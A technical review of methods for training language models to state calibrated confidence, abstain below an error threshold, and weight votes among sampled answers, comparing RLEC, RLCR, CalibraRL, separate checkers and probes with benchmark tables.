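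On problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, the model refused about as often at low values of the threshold t as at high ones. It even refused questions at t = 0, where mistakes carried no penalty. Wu and colleagues attributed this to noise from training on so many thresholds at once. The paper on a related method, Reinforced Hesitation, argued that a single model lacks the capacity to serve every tolerance for error.

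*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) found a simpler cause in the training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO samples several responses to a question, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages each response.

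Suppose the model writes eight responses to a question, of which six are wrong answers and two are "I don't know".

| | t = 0.5 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for a wrong answer | −1 | −9 |
| Advantage of abstaining, with the division | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Advantage of a wrong answer, with the division | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Advantage of abstaining, without the division | 0.75 | 6.75 |
| Advantage of a wrong answer, without the division | −0.25 | −2.25 |

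With the division, the model learns the same thing from a penalty of 9 as from a penalty of 1 in every group that contains only two different rewards. A group with a single reward provides no training signal. Only groups that mix right answers, wrong answers and abstentions still carry information about t. He and colleagues found that such groups were rare and became rarer during training. Sampling 16 responses instead of 8 didn't solve the problem.

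Their method, RLEC (Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Confidence Targets), drops the division, as Damani and colleagues had already done for RLCR. That creates a new difficulty, because the penalty grows without limit as t approaches 1 and a few questions with strict thresholds can dominate the training. RLEC therefore multiplies all three rewards by (1 − t)^b. If an answer has probability p of being right, then

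expected reward for answering = (1 − t)^(b − 1) · (p − t).

The expected reward for answering is positive exactly when p is above t, whatever the value of b. At t = 0.9, a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores −9 when b is 0, but these scores shrink to 0.1 and −0.9 when b is 1. RLEC starts with b = 0 so that differences between thresholds affect the model strongly early in training, then raises b steadily to 1 to keep later updates stable.

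### How well RLEC follows the threshold

He and colleagues trained two Qwen3 base models, with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters, on 15,000 mathematics problems and 15,000 HotpotQA questions, then tested them on eight benchmarks. As t rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the smaller model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of its released answers rose from about 68% to 81%. In a re-run of Wu and colleagues' method, t had almost no effect. When He and colleagues put the division back into RLEC, t also stopped having an effect, which is good evidence that the division was the cause.

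The models can still miss the accuracy threshold a user sets. With a threshold of 90%, the smaller model was right about 81% of the time. Results were worst on factual recall. On SimpleQA-Verified, a set of obscure factual questions, the larger model's accuracy averaged 37 percentage points below the threshold.

RLEC offers fine control over how often the model abstains. He et al. varied t in steps of 0.01 on two years of AIME problems, and the abstention rate rose steadily. The number of wrong answers fell much faster than the number of right ones. The RLCR model they trained for comparison gave its confidence to only one decimal place, so it allowed no finer adjustment.

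To compare the two methods, He and colleagues used a net score. A right answer earns 1 − t, a wrong one costs t, and an abstention earns nothing. RLCR already trains for this score. A model that states confidence q answers at every threshold up to q, so with y equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, its net score over all thresholds is

∫₀^q (y − t) dt = qy − q²/2,

which is exactly half the RLCR reward. The table shows averages over ten thresholds from 0 to 0.9, with all test questions pooled. The shortfall is the amount by which accuracy among released answers falls below t.

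| Model | Method | Accuracy when always answering | Net score | Average shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | RLCR | 57.4% | 0.235 | 0.090 |
| 4 billion | RLEC | 57.4% | 0.214 | 0.013 |
| 30 billion | RLCR | 64.2% | 0.236 | 0.025 |
| 30 billion | RLEC | 64.1% | 0.261 | 0.001 |

RLCR's shortfall of 0.090 is mostly a product of the scoring. He et al. count accuracy as zero when a model releases no answers. A model that released nothing at t = 0.9 and met the other nine thresholds would have an average shortfall of 0.9/10, or 0.090. RLCR has exactly this shortfall even on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems of which it solves 93%. The smaller RLCR model evidently almost never stated a confidence of 0.9 or more, so it released no answers at that threshold.

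RLCR had the better net score in the smaller model and RLEC in the larger one, and each figure comes from a single training run. The larger models' curves of error against coverage were also close, with RLEC slightly better when all questions were pooled and RLCR slightly better when every benchmark was weighted equally. RLEC shows little sign of separating right answers from wrong ones any better than RLCR. It does offer finer control and, at 30 billion parameters, stricter settings than RLCR could reach.

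### What a fixed penalty loses

Most abstention training uses a fixed confidence threshold for answering. TruthRL gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the chance of being right is above 50%. A user who will accept only 10% errors needs a model retrained with a penalty of 9 for wrong answers. Reinforced Hesitation trains a separate model for each penalty. If the model stated its confidence, an operator would only have to raise the threshold.

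*CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varies the reward for abstaining by question. It counts the right and wrong answers among the responses sampled for a question and uses these counts to compute the probability that the model's accuracy on that question is below 50%. If one of six answers is right, this probability is 0.94 and the reward for abstaining is 0.44, but if five of six are right, the reward is −0.44. This discourages the model from abstaining on questions it can usually answer, but the 50% threshold is still fixed during training.

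Zhang and colleagues compared CalibraRL with TruthRL on three sets of questions, giving every model the same five Wikipedia passages for each question. They report accuracy among released answers, and coverage, the share of questions answered, can be calculated from their other figures.

| Starting model | Method | Accuracy of released answers | Coverage | Right answers, share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
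| Llama 3 8B | TruthRL | 64.6% | 63% | 42% |
| Llama 3 8B | CalibraRL | 68.7% | 50% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | TruthRL | 60.3% | 61% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | CalibraRL | 65.2% | 59% | 40% |

CalibraRL gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones with Qwen, but with Llama it mainly led the model to abstain more often. Zhang and colleagues also trained Llama with thresholds of 25% and 75% instead of 50%. Accuracy rose with the threshold on one dataset but hardly changed on another, so even retraining is an unreliable way to get a different trade-off.

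Learning to abstain at one threshold doesn't teach a model to state good probabilities. Damani and colleagues trained a model with a reward of 0.5 for abstaining, halfway between the rewards for a wrong answer and a right one. They then told it to answer every question and state its confidence. On HotpotQA, its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.61 and an ECE of 0.31, compared with 0.69 and 0.03 for RLCR. The test didn't measure how well the model abstains, since it wasn't allowed to, but the results show that its confidence would be of little use for voting or escalation.

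### Checking answers with a separate scorer

A separate checker reads the question and the proposed answer and returns a probability that the answer is right. Developers usually train it with cross-entropy (the logarithmic score) or squared error (the Brier score). Both are proper scoring rules, so a checker's confidence is also trained confidence. Unlike RLCR's confidence, it comes from another network or an added component, which runs after the answer is complete.

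A separate checker can't change the answer, so it can't improve its own score by making the answer worse. When Damani and colleagues rewarded an answering model only for its Brier score, its accuracy fell to zero.

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, tested how much training improves a checker. Qwen3-14B wrote one short answer to each question without consulting any documents. A checker then judged whether the answer was "True" or "False", and the difference between its scores for the two words was its raw confidence. The baseline checker was the same Qwen3-14B without further training. The trained checker, which they call a selector, had a small set of added weights fitted to 8,000 labelled answers to 2,000 questions from TriviaQA, a trivia dataset. They converted both checkers' raw confidence to probabilities with a two-parameter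 curve fitted on another 500 TriviaQA questions, and released an answer if its probability exceeded the threshold.

The test used 2,000 new TriviaQA questions and 500 from NQ-Open, another set of short factual questions. Each cell below gives the untrained checker first and the selector second, averaged over three training runs. Net score is defined as in the RLEC comparison, so a system that never answers scores zero.

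| Test set and threshold | Coverage | Errors among answers | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, 0.65 | 40.2% → about 41% | 23.0% → 16.2% | 0.048 → 0.077 |
| TriviaQA, 0.85 | 0.1% → 20.9% | 0% → 11.3% | 0.000 → 0.008 |
| TriviaQA, both | 20.2% → 30.9% | 23.0% → 14.5% | 0.024 → 0.042 |
| NQ-Open, 0.65 | 21.2% → 14.7% | 63.2% → 45.7% | −0.060 → −0.016 |
| NQ-Open, 0.85 | 0.2% → 4.3% | 100% → 33.8% | −0.002 → −0.008 |
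| NQ-Open, both | 10.7% → 9.5% | 63.6% → 43.0% | −0.031 → −0.012 |

On TriviaQA, the selector raised coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut errors from 23.0% to 14.5%. Nearly all the extra coverage came at the 0.85 threshold, where the untrained checker released only two answers. At 0.65, the selector and the checker released about the same number of answers, but fewer of the selector's were wrong. The selector raised the net score by an average of 0.018 (99% interval 0.010 to 0.026), with a gain in all three runs.

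The extra labels alone don't explain the gain. Terven and colleagues used the same 8,000 examples to refit the curve on the untrained checker's scores, and the net score stayed at 0.024. Such a curve can rescale the scores but can't improve the ranking of the answers. The selector ranked them better, with an AUROC of 0.85 against 0.78.

On NQ-Open, the selector did worse than a system that never answers. Its ranking transferred well, with an AUROC of 0.79 against 0.65 for the untrained checker, but its probabilities did not. At a threshold of 0.65, at least 65% of the released answers need to be right for the net score to be positive, and only 54% were. Terven and colleagues had fitted the calibration curve on TriviaQA and didn't refit it for NQ-Open.

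Strict marking accounts for part of the loss on NQ-Open, because an answer counted as right only if it matched a reference exactly. A review of 150 responses found 40 that were right but had been marked wrong under this rule. Correcting the reviewed responses raised the selector's net score on NQ-Open to −0.004, with a 95% interval from −0.015 to 0.006, so never answering may not be better than using the selector. The gain on TriviaQA hardly changed.

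Terven and colleagues also trained Qwen3-14B itself to abstain, in twelve small reinforcement-learning runs on 504 questions each. They varied the group size, the number of thresholds per question, and whether the reward used the prompt's threshold or a fixed 0.75. None of these choices made a consistent difference. Using the prompt's threshold raised the net score by 0.036 on average, but the interval ran from −0.022 to 0.084. The best version scored 0.009 on TriviaQA, lower than the untrained checker. These runs trained abstention without stated confidence, so they provide no evidence about RLCR.

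Terven and colleagues dropped the division by the standard deviation and used rewards of 1 − t and −t, which are RLEC's rewards with b fixed at 1. Raising the threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 still lowered coverage by only 2 percentage points. The model that He and colleagues trained also barely distinguished thresholds when b was 1 throughout. Dropping the division is apparently not enough to make a model respond to the threshold, and it seems to need large penalties early in training as well. The comparison is loose because RLEC's training set was about 60 times as large as Terven and colleagues'.

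### Checkers against trained stated confidence

Terven and colleagues compared their selector with an untrained checker. Damani and colleagues compared checkers with RLCR. Their classifier was a second copy of Qwen2.5-7B, trained with cross-entropy to judge the correctness-only model's responses. Rodriguez and Rohrbach measured coverage for the same kind of classifier. The table shows their C@5 figures alongside the AUROC figures from Damani and colleagues.

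| Training → test | AUROC, classifier | AUROC, RLCR | C@5, classifier | C@5, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics → mathematics | 0.78 | 0.67 | 33.6% | 0.8% |
| Mathematics → other subjects | 0.55 | 0.60 | 1.5% | 4.9% |
| HotpotQA → HotpotQA | 0.66 | 0.69 | 14.2% | 34.7% |
| HotpotQA → other benchmarks | 0.58 | 0.68 | 6.0% | 12.3% |

On mathematics, the classifier was clearly better than RLCR. Its continuous scores rarely tie, which helps at strict tolerances. But its AUROC fell almost to chance on other subjects, and after training on HotpotQA it did worse than RLCR everywhere. CARE, which trains stated confidence to be more varied, had a higher C@5 than the classifier in all four rows.

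Training the classifier with squared error instead of cross-entropy made little difference on familiar subjects, where AUROC was 0.78 in mathematics and 0.65 on HotpotQA. On unfamiliar subjects it was 0.57 and 0.60, still below RLCR. A linear probe, which computes confidence as a weighted sum of the answering model's last-layer activations, did worse. Its AUROC was 0.65 in mathematics, 0.55 on HotpotQA and 0.53 on unfamiliar subjects after either kind of training.

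Damani and colleagues suggest that RLCR transfers better because the model reasons about its doubts, has to keep adjusting its confidence as its answers improve, and can use the same internal knowledge to answer and to judge its confidence. They tested the first explanation by having RLCR skip its written analysis. On unfamiliar subjects, its ECE then rose from 0.21 to 0.26, slightly above the classifier's 0.24, so the analysis seems to help the confidence transfer. Some of the difference in C@5 also comes from accuracy. After training on mathematics, RLCR got 56.6% of the other questions right, while the classifier's answering model got 52.5%. The selector of Terven and colleagues may have ranked NQ-Open answers well because both of their datasets consist of short factual questions, which is a much smaller change than going from mathematics to trivia.

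Wu and colleagues tested a checker that some reinforcement learning methods already produce. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a second network, called the critic, to predict the reward a response will get. If the reward depends only on correctness, the critic estimates the probability that the response is right, and it learns to do so by minimizing squared error. Wu and colleagues compared the critic's prediction at the last token with stated confidence trained on the same reward as RLCR. Both methods started from Qwen3-4B-Instruct and trained only on mathematics. Wu and colleagues measured ECE with a smoothed version that needs no bins.

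| Test set | AUROC, stated | AUROC, critic | ECE, stated | ECE, critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| BeyondAIME | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| SimpleQA | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.67 |

In mathematics, stated confidence ranked answers slightly better than the critic did, but the critic was better calibrated on two of the three tests. BeyondAIME has only 100 problems, so small differences there mean little. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, the critic ranked answers slightly better but was badly overconfident. Only 3% of the answers it judged were right, so a threshold chosen on mathematics would let through a lot of errors. As with NQ-Open, the ranking carried over to the new subject better than the probabilities did.

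The critic also can't locate a mistake within a response. Wu and colleagues saw its prediction fall when the reasoning reached a contradiction, but not at the earlier step that contained the error.

### What each method costs to run

The methods differ in how much work they add to each answer and in what an operator has to do when the tolerance for error changes.

| Method | Extra work per answer | To apply a new threshold |
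|---|---|---|
| Abstention with a fixed penalty | None | Train again |
| RLEC | None | Generate the response again |
| Stated confidence (RLCR) | About 20 tokens on HotpotQA, or 160 with a written analysis | Compare the same number again |
| Linear probe | Almost none | Compare the same number again |
| Separate classifier or critic | A second network reads the question and response | Compare the same number again |

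The token counts come from Damani and colleagues, whose model trained only for correctness wrote 92 tokens per HotpotQA question. The written analysis therefore makes up a large share of the tokens when answers are short.

Rodriguez and Rohrbach say that running a separate classifier takes twice the resources of running a single model. This is reasonable for memory, since the system holds two models of the same size. It probably overstates the time, because a classifier only reads the response and returns one score, and reading text is faster than generating it. The selector of Terven and colleagues needs little extra memory because it adds only a small set of weights to the answering model. Like the untrained checker, it still needs a second pass over each answer. Each training run for the selector took about 40 minutes on one machine, compared with about two hours for each abstention run.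 A critic needs no extra training with PPO, but GRPO doesn't produce one.

A smaller classifier would take less compute, and Damani and colleagues tried sizes of 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on HotpotQA. They trained one set on the correctness-only model's responses and another on RLCR's responses with the stated confidence removed. The two 7-billion-parameter classifiers did about equally well, but the smaller ones did better with RLCR's responses, which include the written analysis. An operator who uses a smaller checker may therefore need the model to generate more tokens per answer.

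## Choosing among several sampled answers

A system can also use extra computation to ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in each response, and then release one of the answers. Confidence can guide the choice if the model gives right answers higher confidence than wrong answers to the same question. A model can be well calibrated, and even rank answers well across a whole test set, without meeting this condition.

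### Three rules for choosing

Suppose the model writes n responses, and response i contains the answer aᵢ with confidence cᵢ.

| Rule | Answer chosen |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | the answer a with the largest Σᵢ 1[aᵢ = a] |
| Highest confidence | the answer aⱼ from the response j with the largest confidence cⱼ |
| Confidence-weighted vote | the answer a with the largest Σᵢ cᵢ · 1[aᵢ = a] |

The bracket equals 1 if response i gives answer a, and 0 otherwise. A majority vote counts the responses that give each answer, while a weighted vote adds up their confidence. Papers often call majority voting "self-consistency" and choosing the single best-scoring response "best-of-N".

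Suppose the model answers the earlier question about Ole Rømer five times, giving 1676 (the correct answer) twice and 1675 three times. The table shows which answer each rule chooses for three sets of confidence values.

| Confidence in 1676 | Confidence in 1675 | Majority vote | Highest confidence | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.8 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 1675 (3 to 2) | 1676 | 1676 (1.7 to 1.0) |
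| 0.9, 0.8 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 1675 (3 to 2) | 1676 | 1675 (1.8 to 1.7) |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1675 (3 to 2) | five-way tie | 1675 (1.5 to 1.0) |

When every confidence is 0.5, the weighted vote becomes a majority vote. The highest-confidence rule breaks the tie at random, so it has a 40% chance of picking 1676, which is no better than sampling one response. If none of the responses had contained 1676, no rule could have chosen it.

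### Confidence has to differ within a question

Wu and colleagues point out that confidence must differ between questions to be useful for abstention, but must differ between answers to the same question to be useful for selection. In their example, a model gives two answers to one question, one right and one wrong, and states a confidence of 1/2 for both. It gives three answers to a second question, one of them right, and states 1/3 for each. These confidences are perfectly calibrated. A threshold of 0.4 would release answers to the first question and withhold answers to the second, which the model gets right less often. But confidence can't help select the right answer to either question, because it is the same for every answer to that question.

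A model's confidence can score well on standard metrics without helping to choose among answers to the same question. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that is right 95% of the time on easy questions and 5% of the time on hard ones, and whose confidence is always 0.95 on easy questions and 0.05 on hard ones. With equal numbers of easy and hard questions, its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero and its AUROC is 0.95. But a confidence-weighted vote would give the same result as a majority vote on every question, because all the answers to a given question have the same confidence.

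Training with a proper scoring rule rewards separating right from wrong answers to the same question, but a model can get most of the reward from difficulty alone. In this example, a constant confidence of 0.5 has a Brier score of 0.25. Stating 0.95 or 0.05 according to the question's difficulty lowers the score to 0.0475. Assigning 1 to every right answer and 0 to every wrong one would lower it by only another 0.0475. CalibSFT, the fine-tuning step described earlier, addresses this directly by giving right answers higher confidence targets than wrong answers to the same question.

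To measure what voting needs, Taubenfeld and colleagues define *within-question discrimination*. They take every possible pair of one right and one wrong answer to the same question, and compute

within-question discrimination = pairs in which the right answer has higher confidence / all pairs.

Chance performance is 50% when there are no ties. A tie counts as a failure, so the model in the example scores zero. The measure gives the most weight to questions where half of the model's responses are right. With 30 responses, 15 right and 15 wrong answers form 225 pairs, while one right and 29 wrong answers form only 29.

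### Why adding up confidence is a heuristic

An answer's total in a weighted vote is the number of responses that give it multiplied by their average confidence. The answer with the highest total is not guaranteed to be the one most likely to be right. If each confidence were the probability that the answer is correct, the best choice would be the answer with the highest confidence, however often the model gave it. Suppose two of ten responses give one answer at 0.5 confidence and the other eight give another at 0.4. The weighted vote chooses the more common answer, 3.2 to 1.0, although the rarer one would be more likely to be right. Adding confidences works in practice only to the extent that an answer's frequency provides information about its correctness that the confidence doesn't.

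There is an optimal rule for independent voters. Suppose a question has two possible answers, equally likely beforehand, and voter i is right with probability pᵢ regardless of what the others say. Bayes' rule then gives each vote the weight

wᵢ = ln(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)),

which is the log-odds of being right. A voter who is right half the time gets no weight, and a voter who is usually wrong gets a negative one. In the first row of the Rømer table, the total would be 3.58 for 1676 and −2.10 for 1675, so the hesitant votes for 1675 would count against it.

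Responses from one model are not independent, because they come from the same network and repeat the same misconceptions. If ten independent responses, each 80% reliable, agreed on an answer, the odds in its favor would be 4¹⁰ to 1, or about a million to one, but if all ten repeat one belief that has an 80% chance of being true, the odds are still 4 to 1. Log-odds weights also become infinite at a confidence of 1, so a single overconfident response could decide the vote. Adding the confidences directly limits the damage because no response can count for more than 1.

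Taubenfeld and colleagues weight each response in proportion to e^(c/T), where c is its confidence and T is a constant chosen on a tenth of the labelled questions. A very large T makes the weights nearly equal and gives a majority vote, while a T close to zero gives nearly all the weight to the response with the highest confidence. In the second row of the Rømer table, T = 1 selects 1675 and T = 0.2 selects 1676. The right T depends on how widely a model's confidence values are spread, so T has to be chosen separately for each model and each source of confidence.

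### What untrained confidence already achieves

Taubenfeld and colleagues tested weighted voting on nine open models that had 2 to 123 billion parameters and no special confidence training. They took questions from two mathematics datasets, a broad knowledge exam and a set of reasoning puzzles. They sampled 30 responses to each question and compared voting rules on random subsets of those responses.

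The study used four measures of confidence. For two of them, the model stated its confidence, either as 0 or 1 or on a scale from 0 to 100. The third was the average probability of the response's tokens. The fourth, P(True), was the probability the model assigned to 1 when asked to judge its answer as 0 or 1. The table shows results for weighted votes among ten responses, averaged over models and datasets. ECE was calculated after rescaling the confidence.

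| Source of confidence | Responses a majority vote needs to do as well | Relative gain in accuracy | Within-question discrimination | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, 0 or 1 | 11.1 | 0.2% | 52.2% | 0.005 |
| Stated, 0 to 100 | 14.4 | 0.4% | 56.1% | 0.046 |
| Token probability | 14.6 | 0.8% | 59.0% | 0.090 |
| P(True) | 18.6 | 1.1% | 62.3% | 0.030 |

With P(True), ten responses matched the accuracy of majority voting with 18.6, a saving of 46%. The judgment adds little computation, since the model reads about 20 extra tokens and writes one. The relative gain in accuracy was only 1.1%, which would raise an accuracy of 70% to about 70.8%. The saving is large because majority voting improves so slowly after the first few responses that it needs many more samples to match even a small gain.

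The best-calibrated source, a bare 0 or 1, was the least useful for voting. P(True) had the second-lowest ECE and the largest gain, so these results don't show that good calibration harms voting. Ranking the four sources by within-question discrimination gave the same order as ranking them by their gains from voting, but four sources are too few to show how well discrimination would predict the results of other methods.

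The adjustable weights account for part of the benefit. When Taubenfeld and colleagues simply added up P(True), the saving fell from 46% to 32%. With stated confidence on the 100-point scale, it fell from 30% to 20%. A test that adds up raw confidence may therefore understate how much confidence can help.

Untrained confidence was less useful when models searched for information. In *Beyond Confidence*, Kook, So and colleagues (2026) studied five language models that answered questions by searching and reading documents over many steps. Each model made eight separate attempts per question. The researchers weighted each attempt's vote with DeepConf, a score based on token probabilities in the least certain stretch of the attempt.

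Across the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, DeepConf raised accuracy over majority voting by an average of only 0.9 percentage points. Accuracy rose in 12 combinations, stayed the same in six and fell in two. Most benchmarks had 150 questions or fewer, so many of these differences amount to one or two answers.

Kook and colleagues trace the problem to copying. A model assigns high probability to words it copies from a document in its context, whether or not they answer the question. Across 830 questions from one benchmark, the median attempt copied 93% of its content words. As copying increased, the share of variation in DeepConf scores that came from differences between attempts at the same question fell from 0.39 to 0.20. Excluding the copied words from the calculation restored these differences but didn't make them any better at separating right attempts from wrong ones, so the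 lack of variation is only part of the explanation.

Kook and colleagues got better results with a simpler signal. They weighted each attempt by the share of words in its final answer that also appeared in the best-matching document it had retrieved. This beat majority voting in all 20 combinations, by an average of 3.3 points. The advantage was largest on 122 questions that only one or two of the eight attempts got right. On those, voting with word overlap was right 84% of the time, compared with 49% for DeepConf. The study didn't vote with stated confidence, trained or untrained, but its results are a strong baseline for any model-generated confidence in search tasks.

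### Tests with trained confidence

Damani and colleagues tested all three rules on the RLCR model they had trained on HotpotQA, averaging accuracy over HotpotQA and the six sets of unfamiliar questions. Accuracy rose with the number of samples under every rule. The confidence-weighted vote was more accurate than a majority vote and than choosing the response with the highest confidence. It was also more accurate than choosing or voting by the response's average likelihood, an untrained signal from the same model.

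The weighted vote beat the highest-confidence rule, which suggests that how often an answer is sampled contains information that RLCR's confidence misses. Because the results are averaged curves, they establish the order of the rules better than the size of the gain. They also don't show whether trained confidence would beat P(True), the strongest untrained signal in the study by Taubenfeld and colleagues.

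Wu and colleagues ran a similar test on the 100 problems of BeyondAIME, using the model whose stated confidence they had trained on mathematics. Choosing by trained confidence worked better than majority voting and better than choosing by the stated confidence of a model trained only for correctness. The second comparison doesn't isolate the effect of confidence, because the confidence-trained model was also more accurate on single responses, at 39.5% against 36.1%.

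Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) reported a less favorable result for RLCR in *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*. Their method, RLCM (Reinforcement Learning with Confidence Margin), reads confidence from a probe instead of using the confidence the model states. The probe is a small network that converts the model's internal activations into a number between 0 and 1. Training has four steps.

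1. The model reasons about a problem, and the training program selects several points at which to cut the reasoning short.
2. At each point, the model has to answer immediately, four times over. The share of right answers estimates how likely the reasoning so far is to lead to a right answer.
3. The probe learns to predict this share from the activations at that point.
4. The model receives 1 for a right final answer or −1 for a wrong one, plus 0.1 times a confidence margin.

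The margin is

average confidence at points where at least half the forced answers are right − average confidence at the other points.

If a response has no points of one type, the average confidence for that type counts as zero. The margin therefore equals the response's average confidence if it is on track throughout, and the negative of that average if it is off track throughout. The margin depends only on the response, so RLCM never directly compares different answers to the same question.

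Wang, Zuo and colleagues compared RLCM with RLCR and with correctness-only training. All three methods started from the same 7-billion-parameter reasoning model and used the same mathematics training problems. The voting test used 32 responses per problem on AIME and four on the other benchmarks, with up to about 8,000 tokens per response.

| Training | Source of confidence | Single response | Majority vote | Weighted vote | Change from weighting |
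|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCM | Probe | 62.7% | 73.3% | 74.8% | +1.5 points |
| Correctness-only | Probe | 62.9% | 71.9% | 72.3% | +0.4 points |
| RLCR | Stated | 58.9% | 68.3% | 67.5% | −0.8 points |

Majority voting helped far more than weighting the votes by confidence. For RLCM, a majority vote scored 10.6 points higher than a single response, and weighting the votes by confidence added another 1.5 points. Weighting by RLCR's confidence made the vote slightly worse.

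RLCM's 1.1-point lead over correctness-only training is also hard to interpret. Its probe was trained alongside the model throughout training, while the correctness-only model's probe was trained afterwards, on about 10,000 examples based on 80 problems. Some of the lead may come from a better-trained probe. Each year's AIME test also has only 30 problems, so one problem changes the score on that test by 3.3 points.

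### Why the tests disagree about RLCR

The type of question is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Wu and colleagues also used competition mathematics and stated confidence. They trained the confidence with the same reward as RLCR and found that using it helped. Two of the seven datasets that Damani and colleagues tested were also sets of mathematics problems.

The number of samples can't explain the contrast within the study by Wang, Zuo and colleagues either, because all three methods used the same number. It could still affect comparisons between studies. With four responses, weighting mostly matters when no answer has a clear majority.

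The use of a probe is harder to rule out. Weighting helped both methods that used a probe, including the one with no confidence training, and hurt RLCR, the only method that used stated confidence. But RLCR was also trained differently, and nobody tested voting with a probe's confidence on the RLCR model. Wang, Zuo and colleagues trained a variant of their method with a Brier penalty on the probe's final confidence. Its ECE was 0.22 on AIME 2024 and 0.32 on AIME 2025, almost the same as RLCR's 0.24 and 0.32. A probe evidently doesn't guarantee good calibration under a Brier penalty, but they didn't report how this variant performed in a vote.

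They attribute RLCR's result to its use of a few round numbers for confidence, which they say made its weights nearly uninformative. Rounding alone can't explain why a weighted vote would do worse than a majority vote. If all the responses to a question had the same confidence, the two votes would give the same answer, apart from how ties are broken. The weighted vote can do worse only if confidence differs between responses and is sometimes higher for wrong answers.

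The distribution they present as evidence is also hard to reconcile with their calibration results. It shows RLCR's confidence with a mean of 0.23 and a median of 0.01. But according to those results, all of RLCR's calibration error on the mathematics benchmarks came from overconfidence, so its average confidence must equal its accuracy plus its ECE, and that sum is about 0.68 or more on every one. The distribution must therefore describe some other set of outputs, and it is little help in explaining why the vote got worse.

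A weaker RLCR model is another possible cause. In this re-run, RLCR had an ECE of 0.19 on mathematics, compared with 0.10 on easier benchmarks in the original experiments, and it trained on six responses per question instead of 32. At most, these results suggest that RLCR's stated confidence was poor at separating rival answers in this set-up. They can't show whether the training or the way of reading confidence was at fault. Voting once with the stated confidence and once with a probe, on the same RLCR responses, would separate the two.

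### Confidence in rival answers

If a question has only one right answer, the probabilities of all the possible answers can't add up to more than 1. Damani and colleagues used this to check whether a model's confidence is consistent across responses. They averaged the confidence of all responses that gave the same answer, then added these averages across the different answers:

c̄(1) + c̄(2) + … + c̄(K) ≤ 1,

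where c̄(k) is the average confidence in answer k and K is the number of different answers. The sum can be below 1 because the right answer may be missing from the sample. In the first row of the Rømer table, the averages are 0.85 for 1676 and 0.33 for 1675, so the sum is 1.18 and the confidence is inconsistent.

On HotpotQA, the sums for RLCR were close to 1. On unfamiliar datasets, they exceeded 1 for both RLCR and correctness-only training, though RLCR's sums were much closer to 1. Damani and colleagues note that RLCR can still give high confidence to several contradictory answers.

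This check is more useful for detecting overconfidence than for choosing an answer. Dividing every confidence on the Rømer question by 1.18 would make them sum to 1 but would not change the result of a weighted vote. A model that gives 0.5 to each of two rival answers passes the check, but its confidences don't help choose between them. Consistency matters when the system also has to decide whether the winning answer is good enough to release, because an inflated confidence of 0.85 might pass a threshold that the rescaled value of 0.72 would not.

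Damani and colleagues also examined how much confidence varies within a question. They first kept a response's reasoning and answer fixed and had the RLCR model write 16 new analyses of its uncertainty, each with a new confidence. The values usually differed little, and averaging such values improved the Brier score only modestly. When the model wrote 16 complete responses from scratch, its confidence varied noticeably more. RLCR's confidence therefore responds to differences between solutions to the same question, which voting requires, but the amount of variation doesn't show whether better solutions get higher confidence.

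### Listing several answers in one response

Independent responses give a model no opportunity to compare rival answers. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained models to write several different answers in one response, each with its own confidence. For a list of K answers, the reward is

number of right answers − (1/K) Σᵢ (qᵢ − yᵢ)²,

where qᵢ is the confidence in answer i and yᵢ is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. With a single answer, this is the RLCR reward. The squared error is a proper scoring rule for each answer separately, so the best confidence for each is its own probability of being right. When a question has only one right answer, these probabilities automatically sum to at most 1. Puri and colleagues also enforce that limit through a separate reward for correct formatting, which penalizes repeated answers too.

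They trained Qwen3-8B on three tasks. The DDXPlus task is to give possible diagnoses for a patient, several of which can count as right. The HotpotQA questions each have one right answer but lack one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer them. MBPP consists of short programming tasks that different programs can solve. The table below compares three separate responses from an ordinary RLCR model with one list of three answers. For lists, the last column shows the accuracy of the first answer, which the model generally treats as the most likely.

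| Task | Method | Right answers per set | Tokens per question | Accuracy of one chosen answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Three RLCR responses | 0.65 | 1,378 | 55% |
| Diagnosis | One list | 0.77 | 510 | 43% |
| HotpotQA | Three RLCR responses | 0.22 | 1,782 | 17% |
| HotpotQA | One list | 0.27 | 622 | 19% |
| Programming | Three RLCR responses | 0.89 | 518 | 27% |
| Programming | One list | 1.38 | 251 | 48% |

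Lists contained more right answers than separate responses on all three tasks and used about a third to a half as many tokens. Separate responses often repeated the same answer, while the items in a list were nearly always different.

A better list doesn't always have a better first answer. In diagnosis, the accuracy of the chosen answer fell by 12 percentage points, so a system that has to give a single diagnosis would do better with ordinary RLCR, though a doctor who wants to see several possibilities might prefer the list. The large gain in programming is partly due to a weak baseline. Without any of this training, the model reached 37% when asked for a list, 10 points more than the RLCR model achieved with separate responses.

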